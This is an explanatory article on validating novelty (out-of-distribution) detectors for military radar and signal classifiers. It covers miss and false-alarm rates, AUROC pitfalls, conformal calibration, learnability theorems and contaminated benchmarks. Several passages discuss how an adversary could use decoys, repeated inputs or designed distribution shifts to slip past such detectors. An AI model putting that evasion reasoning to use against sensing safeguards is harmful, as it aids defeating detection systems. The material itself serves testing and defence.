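# Validating novelty detectors for military sensing without examples of the novelties that matter

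## What a novelty detector does and which test cases are missing

A novelty detector works alongside a machine-learning classifier and flags inputs unlike those in the classifier's training data. Machine-learning researchers usually call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a term that Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace to 2017. Their survey also covers four related fields that have much the same aim but developed separately and use different terms for similar things: anomaly detection, open set recognition, outlier detection, and novelty detection in a narrower sense.

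Novelty detectors are useful to armed forces because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned. Its designers assume that inputs in service will resemble the training data. A classifier trained on ten types of vehicle will label an eleventh type as one of the ten, sometimes with high confidence. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal this. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that the best deep-learning systems for radar target recognition reach near-perfect rates on carefully prepared images, such as those in MSTAR, a public set of US military radar images of ground vehicles from the 1990s, but those rates cover only vehicles the systems were trained to recognize.

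Validating a novelty detector means gathering evidence, before anyone relies on it, that it will flag the inputs it should. Testers validate most components by trying them on examples. For a military novelty detector, they do not have the examples that matter most, such as a vehicle that no radar has imaged or a signal that an adversary is saving for a war.

### From radar image to flag

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes it collects along the path of a moving aircraft or satellite. An early processing stage searches the scene for candidate objects and cuts out a small square, called a chip, around each one.

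Suppose engineers have trained a classifier on the ten vehicle types in MSTAR. For each image chip, it outputs ten nonnegative numbers that sum to one, which the engineers read as its confidence in each type. The simplest novelty score is one minus the largest of these numbers. A chip whose largest number is 0.93, for a T-72 tank, scores 0.07, while a chip whose largest number is only 0.40 scores 0.60 and looks much more novel. An unfamiliar vehicle could also score 0.07 if it shares the features the network uses to tell tanks from trucks.

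Other designs compute the score differently. A distance-based detector measures how far the network's internal description of the chip lies from the nearest descriptions of training chips. A density-based detector fits a probability model to the known data and gives high scores to improbable inputs. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists reconstruction methods as a separate family. In these methods, a second network learns to reproduce known inputs, and a poor reproduction counts as a sign of novelty.

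All of these yield one score per chip, which the detector compares with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the detector flags the chip, and the system withholds the label "T-72" and sends the chip to a human analyst. Otherwise, the system releases the label to the next stage, such as a map display or a list of targets.

One way to choose the threshold is to look at the scores of known chips and decide how many unnecessary flags the analysts can handle. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* reported in 2024 that developers in SAR research generally tune the threshold beforehand on a few test samples, and that it becomes less accurate as the detector meets more new kinds of target.

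### Two error rates and one summary score

A detector can go wrong by flagging a vehicle that the classifier knows, which is a false alarm, or by releasing a label for something novel, which is a miss. The false alarm rate is the share of known inputs that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of novel inputs that it lets through. (A warning for anyone who goes on to the research literature: Yang and colleagues count the known inputs as the "positives", so that their "false positive rate" is the miss rate.)

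In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 known chips and 100 novel ones, and sets the threshold so that exactly 50 of the known chips score above it, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. Detector A gives 80 of the novel chips a higher score than any known chip. The other 20 score in the middle of the known range, with 500 known chips below them and 500 above. Detector A therefore flags 80 novel chips and misses 20, a miss rate of 20%.

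Published results often omit both rates and give the AUROC instead. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which traces the trade-off between the two kinds of error as the threshold moves. The AUROC is also the probability that the detector scores a randomly drawn known chip as more familiar than a randomly drawn novel one. It is 50% for a detector that guesses at random and 100% for one that separates known from novel chips perfectly. In the example there are 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 possible pairs. Detector A orders all 1,000 pairs correctly for each of its 80 easy chips and 500 pairs for each of the 20 hard ones, so it gets 80,000 + 10,000 = 90,000 pairs right, an AUROC of 90%.

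Two other detectors could reach the same AUROC at the same false alarm rate:

| Detector | Where the 100 novel chips score | Correct pairs | AUROC | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 above every known chip, 20 in the middle of the known range | 90,000 | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| B | All 100 just above the 900th known chip | 90,000 | 90% | 5% | 100% |
| C | 90 above every known chip, 10 below every known chip | 90,000 | 90% | 5% | 10% |

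Detector B is useless at this threshold because it flags none of the novel chips. It rates every one of them as stranger than nine-tenths of the known chips, which gives it a high AUROC, but the threshold sits above the 950th known chip. With 50 false alarms and an AUROC of 90%, a detector can miss anywhere from 6 to 100 novel chips. The range is this wide because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones at which the detector would flag half of all familiar vehicles, which no analyst would tolerate. The AUROC is reasonable for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a military user will work at one threshold and needs the miss rate at a stated false alarm rate.

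Neither error rate depends on how common novelties are, but the share of flags that are correct does. If detector A processes 10,000 chips of which only 10 are novel, it will raise about 500 false alarms and 8 correct flags, so an analyst who reviews them all will find that roughly one flag in 63 is correct. The natural response is to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but leaves the number of misses the same or increases it.

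### Three sorts of novelty

In the example, "novel" meant a vehicle type outside the ten, but an input can be novel in three ways. A detector that handles one may fail on another.

The most familiar kind of novelty is a new object. Li and colleagues give the example of a driving system trained on city streets that encounters a kangaroo. The military equivalent is a type of vehicle or radio emitter that was absent from the training data. Any label the classifier could return would be wrong, so it should not return one.

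A known object can also appear under new conditions. Li and colleagues mention a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer, and scenes in which the light or the weather has changed. Radar images are sensitive to changes that a human observer would hardly notice, especially in viewing angle. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes training a few-shot classifier, which gets only a handful of images per class, on MSTAR images taken at an elevation of 17° and testing it at 30°. That difference is large enough to alter the targets' radar signatures considerably. Radio signals vary at least as much. *JP 3-85*, the 2020 US joint doctrine for operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, describes a signal environment that changes continuously as forces modify old systems, deploy new ones and move their units.

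This second sort of novelty, changed conditions, is hard to score. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers more often use changed conditions to test whether a classifier still works than to test whether a detector notices the change. Suppose the classifier correctly names a T-72 viewed at 30°, an angle outside the training data, and the detector flags the chip. The flag is correct by the definition of novelty but unnecessary for the analyst. If the classifier had misnamed the tank, the analyst would have wanted the flag. Two testers who disagree about whether a detector should flag correctly classified chips can report different miss rates for the same detector on the same chips.

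Finally, an opponent may make an object or a signal look familiar. *JP 3-85* describes deception as feeding erroneous inputs to enemy operators and their processing equipment, for instance by injecting false signals into a radar, often to avoid becoming a target. A similar threat in machine learning is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a network misreads it. Yang and colleagues class adversarial examples as changed conditions, along with changes of style. For validation, that seems to understate the threat. A new vehicle or viewing angle gets whatever novelty score it happens to get, but an opponent who can probe or guess at the detector will look for inputs that score low. In the example, detector A missed 20 of 100 novel chips. If the opponent learns what those 20 have in common and sends only chips like them, detector A's miss rate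 rises from 20% to 100%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Why the examples are missing

Some test cases are missing because the object does not exist yet or because nobody has recorded it with the right sensor. *JP 3-85* describes tens of thousands of spectrum-dependent systems around the world, which continue to spread and improve. A new armoured vehicle may appear in news photographs long before any radar has imaged it from a useful set of angles. A force can narrow such gaps by sending collectors to gather the missing data.

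Trying harder to collect examples helps much less when the equipment's owner is hiding them, and wartime reserve modes are the clearest case. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines these as features of military equipment, from sensors and radios to weapons and countermeasures, and ways of operating it, that help a force as long as enemy commanders do not know about them or misread them until their first use. An enemy who learned of them earlier could exploit them or cancel their effect. A radar with such a mode might switch, on the first night of a war, to a pulse pattern that it has never transmitted where anyone could hear it. The mode is worth having only while the other side has no recording of it, so the owner deliberately keeps the other side from getting test data.

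The consequences are clearest in how US forces update their existing warning equipment, much of which matches signals against stored libraries of threats. According to *JP 3-85*, collectors first record a threat system's signature. Analysts compare it with the signature the equipment is programmed to recognise and mark any mismatch. An intelligence centre then checks whether the mismatch reflects a real change in the system's capability, a malfunction or a collection error. The services then decide whether to change tactics, software or hardware, and they verify the change by simulation, on the bench or on a test range. This procedure cannot start without a recording, and collectors cannot record a reserve mode until its owner first uses it, which is when the warning matters most.

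Some novelties are new only to the equipment. The same doctrine allows forces to tailor their equipment to a region, which usually means storing fewer threats in its memory to save processing time and make the display less ambiguous. An emitter that turns up outside its usual region can then be missing from the equipment's memory even though intelligence services know it well. Recordings exist for these cases, and testers can use them.

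The remaining reason is that the event has not happened. A real crisis would combine jamming, unusual unit movements and that day's civilian network activity in a way no exercise has. The forces would also behave differently. Under *JP 3-85*, US spectrum operations shift from coordinating access to frequencies to competing for superiority over them as a crisis moves towards armed conflict. Peacetime recordings come almost entirely from before that shift, and no collection effort, however well funded, can record what follows it in advance.

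### The error rate that known data cannot supply

A detector has two error rates, but testers can directly measure only the false alarm rate with the available data. Known chips are plentiful. If the detector flags 50 of 1,000 known chips, a tester can estimate the false alarm rate at 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, provided that the known inputs in service resemble those in the test. Testing more chips will narrow the margin.

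Nothing comparable is available for the miss rate, which provably cannot be determined from known data alone. Adding novel chips helps less than one would expect from their number. If all 100 novel chips in the example showed the same bulldozer, they would give a fairly good estimate of the miss rate for that bulldozer, but they would represent only one novelty kind, meaning one distinct source of novel inputs. The tester wants to know the miss rate for the next kind, and for that purpose the sample size is one. The question is how well a detector's score on the kinds a tester can obtain predicts its performance on the kinds an adversary will supply.

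The Pentagon's test rules ask for out-of-distribution data, so testers use stand-in outliers. They may borrow a dataset collected for another purpose and treat its contents as the novelties. They may hold out classes, as in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, where each test run trained the classifier on seven of the ten MSTAR classes, picked at random, and used the other three as outliers. They may simulate outliers. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes computing the radar signatures of a tree and a country house, 21 images of each, and laying them over real MSTAR backgrounds to check that a target detector did not respond to just any pasted-in object. Or they may appoint a red team, which works separately from the developers and tries to make the system fail.

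The choice of stand-in can change the result. The 2023 experiments with held-out MSTAR classes also used other outliers, including synthetic radar images made to match MSTAR's collection conditions. More training images per class made the held-out vehicles significantly easier to detect, but detection of the other outliers stayed about the same. A developer who had tested only on the synthetic images would have concluded that extra training data did little for novelty detection.

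## What can be proved without examples of the novelty

Known data can support a proof about false alarms if future inputs meet one condition, but a comparable proof about misses requires an assumption about the novelties. A military tester then has to ask whether an adversary would respect that assumption.

### Fixing the false alarm rate in advance

The usual way to find a false alarm rate is to choose a threshold and count the flags. Conformal inference, a branch of statistics, reverses the order: the developer chooses the rate and derives the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work this out for novelty detectors. The developer splits the known data into two parts, trains the detector on one and keeps the other as a calibration set, which the detector never sees in training. Each new input then gets a p-value:

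p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new score) / (n + 1)

Here n is the size of the calibration set, and "extreme" means high if high scores indicate novelty. A small p-value means hardly any known chips look as strange as the new one.

With n = 999 and a target of 1%, the detector flags a chip only when its p-value is 1% or less, so at most nine calibration chips may score at least as high as the new one. If 40 do, the p-value is 41/1,000, or 4.1%, and the system releases the label. If the new chip is a known vehicle recorded in the same way as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking, and ten of those places lead to a flag. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 10/1,000, or exactly 1%, if no two scores tie. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives lower and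 upper limits on this chance for other set sizes. With 950 calibration chips, for example, it lies between 0.95% and 1%. With fewer than 99, the smallest possible p-value is above 1%, so the detector can never flag anything at that level.

This proof needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the data, so it holds even for worthless detectors. If the score is a random number unrelated to the chip, the false alarm rate is still 1%, and the miss rate is 99%. Bates and colleagues note that a traditional analysis of how many outliers their tests would catch needs stronger assumptions, including some about the distribution of the outliers, and they use a proxy instead.

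The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to show that, for any one set, the real false alarm rate follows a beta distribution, here with parameters 10 and 990. The rate is therefore between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 1.5% for roughly one set in 15. A developer who wants to be at least 90% sure of staying under 1% should flag only chips that rank in the top six of the 1,000, instead of the top ten. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that works for every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration chips and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Both methods make the detector flag fewer chips, so it may miss more novelties.

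Conformal p-values can also limit the share of flags that are false, which the analyst complained about when only one flag in 63 was correct. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the p-values of all m new chips from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is no more than r × q / m, and flags those r chips. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false flags at or below q, again on average over calibration sets.

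The procedure needs far more calibration data than the 1% threshold did. With 10,000 new chips, ten of them novel, and q = 10%, the r-th smallest p-value must be no more than r/100,000. The smallest p-value that 999 calibration chips allow is 1/1,000, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 chips qualify together. Even if all ten novelties scored above every calibration chip, only about ten known chips would be expected to reach that value with them, so the procedure would almost always flag nothing. Catching those ten novelties takes at least about 10,000 calibration chips. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) makes the general point that the limit calibration size sets on p-values matters much more when novelties are rare.

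### When a crisis changes the known inputs

A critic of the proof should look at the step "recorded in the same way as the other 999". Formally, the new known chip and the calibration chips must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but chips from a single flight on a clear day followed by a chip from another flight in the rain probably aren't. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, concedes that exchangeability is not always realistic and gives the example of data whose order or location carries information. Researchers have extended the method to some such cases.

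A crisis breaks the condition on a larger scale. Known vehicles move in unfamiliar formations under camouflage nets, aircraft image them from different angles because they fly at safer distances, and jamming adds noise to every chip. All of this changes the scores of vehicles that the classifier knows. Suppose the novelty scores of known chips follow a bell curve in peacetime and the threshold is set to flag the top 1%. If the crisis raises every score by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 9%. If it raises them by two, the rate is about 37%, and false alarms on 10,000 known chips increase from 100 to about 3,700. Peacetime data then no longer establish the false alarm rate, the only error rate that known data could settle.

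A developer who knows how conditions have changed can correct for the change by weighting each calibration chip according to how much more or less common its kind has become. If steep viewing angles are three times as frequent as before, a steep-angle chip counts three times. *ConfHit* (2026) restates this method from work by Jin and Candès. But the developer must know the ratio for every input, and nobody will know it when a war begins. The method also fails for conditions missing from the calibration set, such as a form of jamming that nobody has recorded, because there are no examples to weight.

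Engineers can at least watch for the change. While known inputs remain exchangeable, their p-values (with a random tie-break) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a run of uneven p-values is a warning. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) starts from the expectation that p-values will stop being uniform when exchangeability fails, and calculates by how much. The warning may be brief. The method in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) ranks each observation among all earlier ones, and as these include more observations from after the change, the p-values drift back towards uniform.

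The warning may also never come. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructs a large change that leaves the p-values perfectly uniform. Each of his examples is a pair of numbers, x and y, and the score is the probability density of y given x. Before the change, both numbers average 0, and the best guess for y is half of x. He simulates 10,000 pairs, then moves the averages to 2 and 2 for another 10,000. That breaks the relation between the numbers, and a running statistic that grows when p-values are uneven climbs past 10^255. When he moves the averages to 20 and 10 instead, the new pairs form a separate cluster, but 10 is still half of 20. The p-values stay uniform, so the statistic doesn't grow, and no other test on those p-values could have done better.

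How much this matters in practice is debatable. Hallberg Szabadváry thinks perfectly hidden changes may be rare or impossible for most practical scores, and a score that measures distance from the old averages would have detected this one. Predictions of y also remained as good as before, so missing the change did a forecaster no harm, though an intelligence analyst would still want to know that every input had moved. Hallberg Szabadváry adds that an adversary who knows the score and the original data might be able to design such a change. That possibility concerns military users more directly than the chance of meeting one by accident.

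### Why known data leave the miss rate open

The argument about misses can be made without statistics. When a detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of known chips, all the inputs it accepts form a region in the space of possible chips. The detector misses the novelties inside that region and catches the rest, so its miss rate is the share of novelties that fall inside the region.

Suppose one adversary's new vehicles produce chips that all lie outside the region, and another's produce chips that all lie inside it. The training data, calibration data and false alarm rate are the same for both, but the miss rate is 0% against the first adversary and 100% against the second. Collecting more known chips will trace the edge of the region more accurately, but it provides no evidence about which adversary the detector will face. The developer can reduce misses by shrinking the region, but this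 increases false alarms. Only an empty region rules out misses altogether, and a detector with an empty region flags every chip.

Real detectors come close to these extremes. *GradPCA* (2025) compares a new detector of that name with a range of others on small photographs, at thresholds that accept 95% of the known images. On one network, a standard detector that measures distance from the known classes missed 0.4% of the novel images when they showed textures and 82% when they came from iSUN, a collection of scenes. The detector with the lowest average miss rate on that network missed 0.1% of the textures and 58% of the scenes. Each detector used the same known data and threshold in both tests.

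*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data without an assumption about what kind of change took place. The mix of inputs may have changed while the right label for each input stayed the same, or the mix of classes may have changed while each class looked the same as before. The same recordings can fit both explanations, and a method that estimates the error correctly under one will get it wrong under the other. Validating a novelty detector with unlabelled recordings from the crisis is a closely related problem and meets the same difficulty. If the detector suddenly flags 30% of incoming chips, they might show new vehicles or old ones in the rain.

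Some proofs about novelty need only known data, but they can show only that an input is novel, not that it is known. *GradPCA* gives a condition that guarantees an input is novel. Suppose that a network describes each chip by 500 numbers, and that the descriptions of all known chips lie in a flat ten-dimensional slice of that 500-dimensional space. If small changes to a chip produce only small changes in its description, a chip whose description lies outside the slice cannot have come from the known data. In practice the developer has to estimate the slice from a sample, so the description must lie outside it by a margin that depends on the estimation error.

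The certificate is valid whatever the adversary does, which is unusual in this subject. But a chip within the slice may be known or novel, and if the known chips fill all 500 dimensions, the method can certify nothing. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether novelties leave the slice. *GradPCA* cites earlier research in which attackers crafted inputs whose descriptions inside a network mimic those of known data. It argues that its own description, which records how the network's output would respond to changes in the network's weights, is much harder to mimic. That may well be true, but the theorem does not cover it. A certificate also doesn't distinguish a new vehicle from a T-72 at a new angle.

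### Which assumptions make detection learnable

More formally, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when any training procedure could produce a good detector from known data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* defines detection as learnable if some procedure, using only known data, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it as the data grow. The same procedure must do so for every pairing of known and novel data that the assumptions allow.

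They prove that, without assumptions, detection is not learnable by any family of detectors worth considering. The cause is overlap, meaning inputs that either a known object or a novelty could produce. Suppose a decoy sometimes produces exactly the same chip as a real T-72. To make the fewest errors, a detector should flag that chip only if decoys are more common than tanks. The known data contain no decoys, so a detector cannot learn from them which is more common.

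Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable for families of detectors that have limited flexibility (technically, a finite VC dimension) and can accept infinitely many different inputs. This is surprising because limited flexibility is normally what lets a classifier learn from examples, and neural networks of a fixed size generally have it. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible 128 by 128 pixel chips with 256 grey levels has more than 39,000 digits. With so many possible inputs, a proof that learning eventually succeeds is of little use to a tester. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for the AUROC, so using it instead of error rates does not avoid the problem.

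Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection without overlap is unlearnable even with detectors of unlimited flexibility and a weaker goal, under which training must still reach the required accuracy but the number of examples needed doesn't have to be known beforehand. Any finite set of training chips leaves gaps that could contain either known data or novelties, so a detector will do badly in some possible worlds whether or not it flags the gaps. If a share a of all inputs is novel, no procedure can guarantee an expected error below a × (1 − a) in every such world. With 10% novelties that is 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error of 10%.

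Their positive results come from stronger assumptions:

| What one assumes about the inputs | Is detection learnable from known data? |
|---|---|
| No input can be both known and novel | No |
| Every novel input lies more than a stated distance from every known one | Yes |
| No overlap, and the density of the known inputs, or of the novel ones, changes no faster than a stated rate | Yes |
| No overlap, and any blend of known inputs is itself a known input | No, if an input consists of two or more numbers |
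| The same, and the known inputs have a density, so that they cannot pile up on the region's edge | Yes, but without a sample size fixed in advance |

In the second and third rows, the developer can also determine in advance how many training examples will be enough, if the known inputs fit within a region of limited size. Sensor data meet this condition because every sensor has a limited range of readings.

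The assumption of a fixed distance is the easiest to turn into a detector. Suppose the developer knows that every novelty is more than 5 units away from all known inputs. The detector can then accept anything within 5 units of a training chip and flag the rest. It will never miss a novelty, and its false alarms will decrease as more training chips fill in the known region. But the developer has to supply the distance, and if the true gap is 3 units instead of 5, the detector can accept a novelty that is 4 units from a training chip.

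Physical differences will sometimes keep a novelty far from the known data, since a bridge cannot easily pass for a tank. However, a new armoured vehicle on an old tank's hull may be close to the known data without anyone having intended it, and a deceiver will try to be as close as possible. The gap also depends on the units in which distance is measured. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that it may exist in the internal descriptions of a suitably trained network. But training a classifier on ten vehicle types favours the features that separate those ten, and an eleventh type may differ from them only in features that the network discards.

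An adversary has reason to violate even the weakest assumption, that nothing is both known and novel. A jammer that records a known radar's pulse and sends it back produces almost the same input from a different source. US doctrine counts this kind of false signal as deception.

The assumption that density changes gradually can apply to either the novelties or the known data. If it applies to the novelties, few of them can be close to known data, because their density is zero wherever known inputs occur and can rise only slowly from there. An adversary can violate this assumption by finding one input that passes the detector and transmitting it ten thousand times, which makes the density rise sharply at that point. If the assumption applies to the known data instead, the adversary cannot affect whether it holds, and a developer can partly check it. This version is therefore a better basis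 for a proof, although it still requires that novelties and known inputs do not overlap.

The blending assumption fails for raw radar images even when no enemy interferes, because averaging an image of a tank facing north with one of a tank facing east does not produce an image of a tank.

Detectors often score well in tests, which seems hard to reconcile with these theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the usual benchmarks may have "certain good properties", such as a clear gap between known and novel images, and that the methods may be dealing with average cases while the theorems cover the worst case. This is plausible. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable, under suitable conditions, for what they call far novelties, which differ from the known data in both content and style, as photographs differ from handwritten digits. Near novelties resemble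 the known data, as a new tank resembles known tanks. For these, Fang and colleagues leave the theory as an open question and suspect that some cases are unlearnable because the known and novel data overlap.

With this reply, the benchmark results still stand, but they are less useful as evidence about an adversary. If a detector did well because the test novelties were far from the known data, its score applies to other distant novelties, but not to those an opponent deliberately makes similar to the known data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. A tester's claim about the miss rate is therefore incomplete without the assumption that makes it true.

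### How many kinds of novelty a test must include

Sampling offers a weaker kind of proof. If testers could draw novelties at random from the population the detector will face, a run of successful detections would put an upper limit on the miss rate, without any theory about distances or densities. However, it is hard to decide what counts as one draw.

Each independent draw has to be a kind of novelty, because the detector tends to flag or miss all images of one vehicle together. Suppose testers obtain 100 images of each of three unfamiliar vehicles, and the detector flags all 300. Treating the images as 300 independent draws would put the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but the test has only three draws, one per vehicle.

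Let q be the share of all kinds of novelty that the detector would miss. The chance that it misses none of n randomly chosen kinds is (1 − q)^n. If it misses none, the 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Kinds tested, with none missed | 95% upper bound on the share of kinds missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
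| 299 | just under 1% |

So a detector can catch all three kinds it is tested on and still miss most of the kinds it will encounter. A tester who held out each of MSTAR's ten classes in turn, and saw the detector catch them all, would still have an upper bound of 26% on the share of kinds missed. If the detector missed one of the ten, the bound would rise to 39%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 kinds with no misses, or 93 with one.

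Testers also have to decide when a kind counts as missed, because a detector may flag a vehicle from the side but miss it from the front. They might count a kind as missed if the detector misses more than 10% of its images. More images per kind make that judgment more reliable, and 100 images without a miss put the miss rate for that vehicle below about 3%.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee with the same structure in a different field. A planner has seen M probability distributions and wants a decision that will hold up under a new one. The guarantee assumes that the old distributions and the new one are all independent draws from a single parent distribution. Part of the remaining uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of M, so halving it takes four times as many distributions. This holds even if the planner knows each of the M distributions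 perfectly, which is like having unlimited images of every vehicle tested.

Both calculations assume a single parent population, which is the exchangeability assumption applied to kinds instead of chips. Testers can include only the kinds they can buy, borrow, build or simulate. If they test 59 kinds of civilian trucks and farm machines, the 5% bound applies only to vehicles of that sort. Drawing kinds at random from a broad list of foreign military vehicles would help, but the list can contain only known vehicles.

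An opponent does not choose decoys at random. Suppose an opponent could field 1,000 decoy designs, and the detector caught all 59 that testers drew at random. The bound would still allow the detector to miss nearly 50 of the 1,000. If the opponent picked designs blindly, the detector would miss at most about 5% of the time. But an opponent who can try designs against a similar detector needs to find only one of those it misses, and can then use that design every time.

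## Tests on borrowed datasets and held-out classes

Few testers can draw 59 kinds of novelty at random, so most published scores come from a simpler procedure. A researcher trains a classifier on one public dataset, picks a second dataset that shares no classes with it, and treats everything in the second as novel. For example, the first dataset might be CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. Photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, can serve as the outliers. The researcher runs the detector on test images from both datasets and reports the AUROC.

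The main alternative is to hold out classes from the same dataset. This is often a harder test because the same sensor recorded the known and novel images in the same way. When outliers come from elsewhere, a detector may respond to a different camera or image format instead of an unfamiliar object. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excludes two known outlier sets from its public benchmark because obvious artefacts made detection trivial.

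Neither version requires new recordings, and other researchers can repeat either one exactly. It is less clear whether a detector that does well on one set of outliers will do well on another, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs.

### Adding a third dataset

Someone must choose settings for almost every detector, even if only a threshold. Zhang and colleagues point to several earlier works whose developers chose settings using the same outliers on which they then reported results. Such a score partly reflects how well the developers fitted the detector to those particular outliers.

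*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) describes OD-test, a procedure that uses three datasets. A network learns from the known data. The developer then tunes the detector to separate that data from one set of outliers and tests it with a different set. If the known data are handwritten digits, the developer might tune the detector on pictures of clothing and test it on photographs of animals and vehicles.

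Shafaei and colleagues used each of six image datasets in turn as the known data. The outliers came from seven datasets and two types of random noise. The compatible combinations gave 46 pairs for the ordinary two-dataset test and 308 triplets for OD-test. Each test contained equal numbers of known and novel images, and the score was the share of images the detector sorted correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

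One method tested was a plain two-class classifier trained on the known data and the tuning outliers. It separated those two datasets almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. At a false alarm rate of 5%, that accuracy would mean missing 59% of the novel images. Other methods that did well on pairs of datasets also failed on triplets, and the ordinary test generally overstated the performance of a method more when the method had more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers.

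Results also depended on the known data. A detector that compared each image's pixels with those of the nearest training images did as well as any other on small, simple pictures, but performed only slightly better than chance on larger photographs. The best method for realistic photographs was ODIN, which slightly alters each image and rescales the classifier's confidence before applying a threshold, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%.

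The number of classes mattered as well as image size. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but 100 classes instead of ten. Almost every method did significantly worse with CIFAR-100 as the known data. A military classifier that has to distinguish dozens of vehicles may therefore be harder to protect with a novelty detector than one trained on the ten in MSTAR.

These accuracies are for detectors from 2019, but reusing outliers is a problem with any detector. OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate outlier classes for training, tuning and testing. Zhang and colleagues admit that in the benchmark's first version, the outliers available for training overlapped with those in the test.

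The 308 triplets in OD-test reuse the same nine sources of outliers, so they are far from independent trials. The error bars that Shafaei and colleagues calculated across them are therefore probably too narrow to predict how a detector would perform on outliers from a tenth source.

### Outliers that are not novel

Keeping the datasets apart doesn't help if the supposed outliers contain known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked outlier sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They looked through 400 random images from each set, ignored the unclear ones, and counted those that showed an object from any of the 1,000 known classes:

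| Outlier set | Share of images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap was between class labels. The Places set has a class called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet-1K has one called "hay". In other images the label did not overlap, but a known object was in view, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

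Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are. A detector that flags every truly novel image and accepts 95% of known ones would still appear to miss about 57% of the outliers in the Places set. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, some measured miss rates fell by more than half.

The error also favours weaker detectors. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a strong network recognised a pole, a known class, and so accepted the image. A weaker network recognised nothing and flagged it. The test scored the strong network's result as a miss and the weaker network's as a success.

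Someone testing a novelty detector on radar images could easily repeat this mistake. Borrowed farmland scenes may contain a parked truck of a type the classifier was trained to recognize, and radar images are much harder to check by eye than photographs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO to replace the contaminated sets. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image by hand. If a detector missed none of the 64 classes, the calculation in the previous section would put the share of kinds it misses below 5%, but only if the classes were a random sample. They chose the classes for difficulty and variety instead, and say that there is no way to sample randomly from everything a detector might encounter.

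Even the detector with the lowest average miss rate, at a 5% false alarm rate, missed 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they confused with bagels. The fur seal images contained enough information to tell the animals apart, because a classifier that had fur seals among its classes identified 92% of them. A second detector with a good average rarely did better on the classes that the first often missed, and it failed on some that the first caught. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the miss rate for every class alongside the average. For a military test, that would mean a separate figure for each novel vehicle or emitter.

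### Why no detector wins everywhere

Even with clean outliers and separate tuning, the ranking of detectors depends on the datasets. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared popular detectors on 16 pairs of known and outlier datasets, without using any outliers for tuning. The detectors included the simple confidence score from the first section, ODIN, and Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average of the nearest known class, adjusted for how the training data spread out in each direction. None of them beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance came closest, beating ODIN on 12 pairs and the confidence score on 14.

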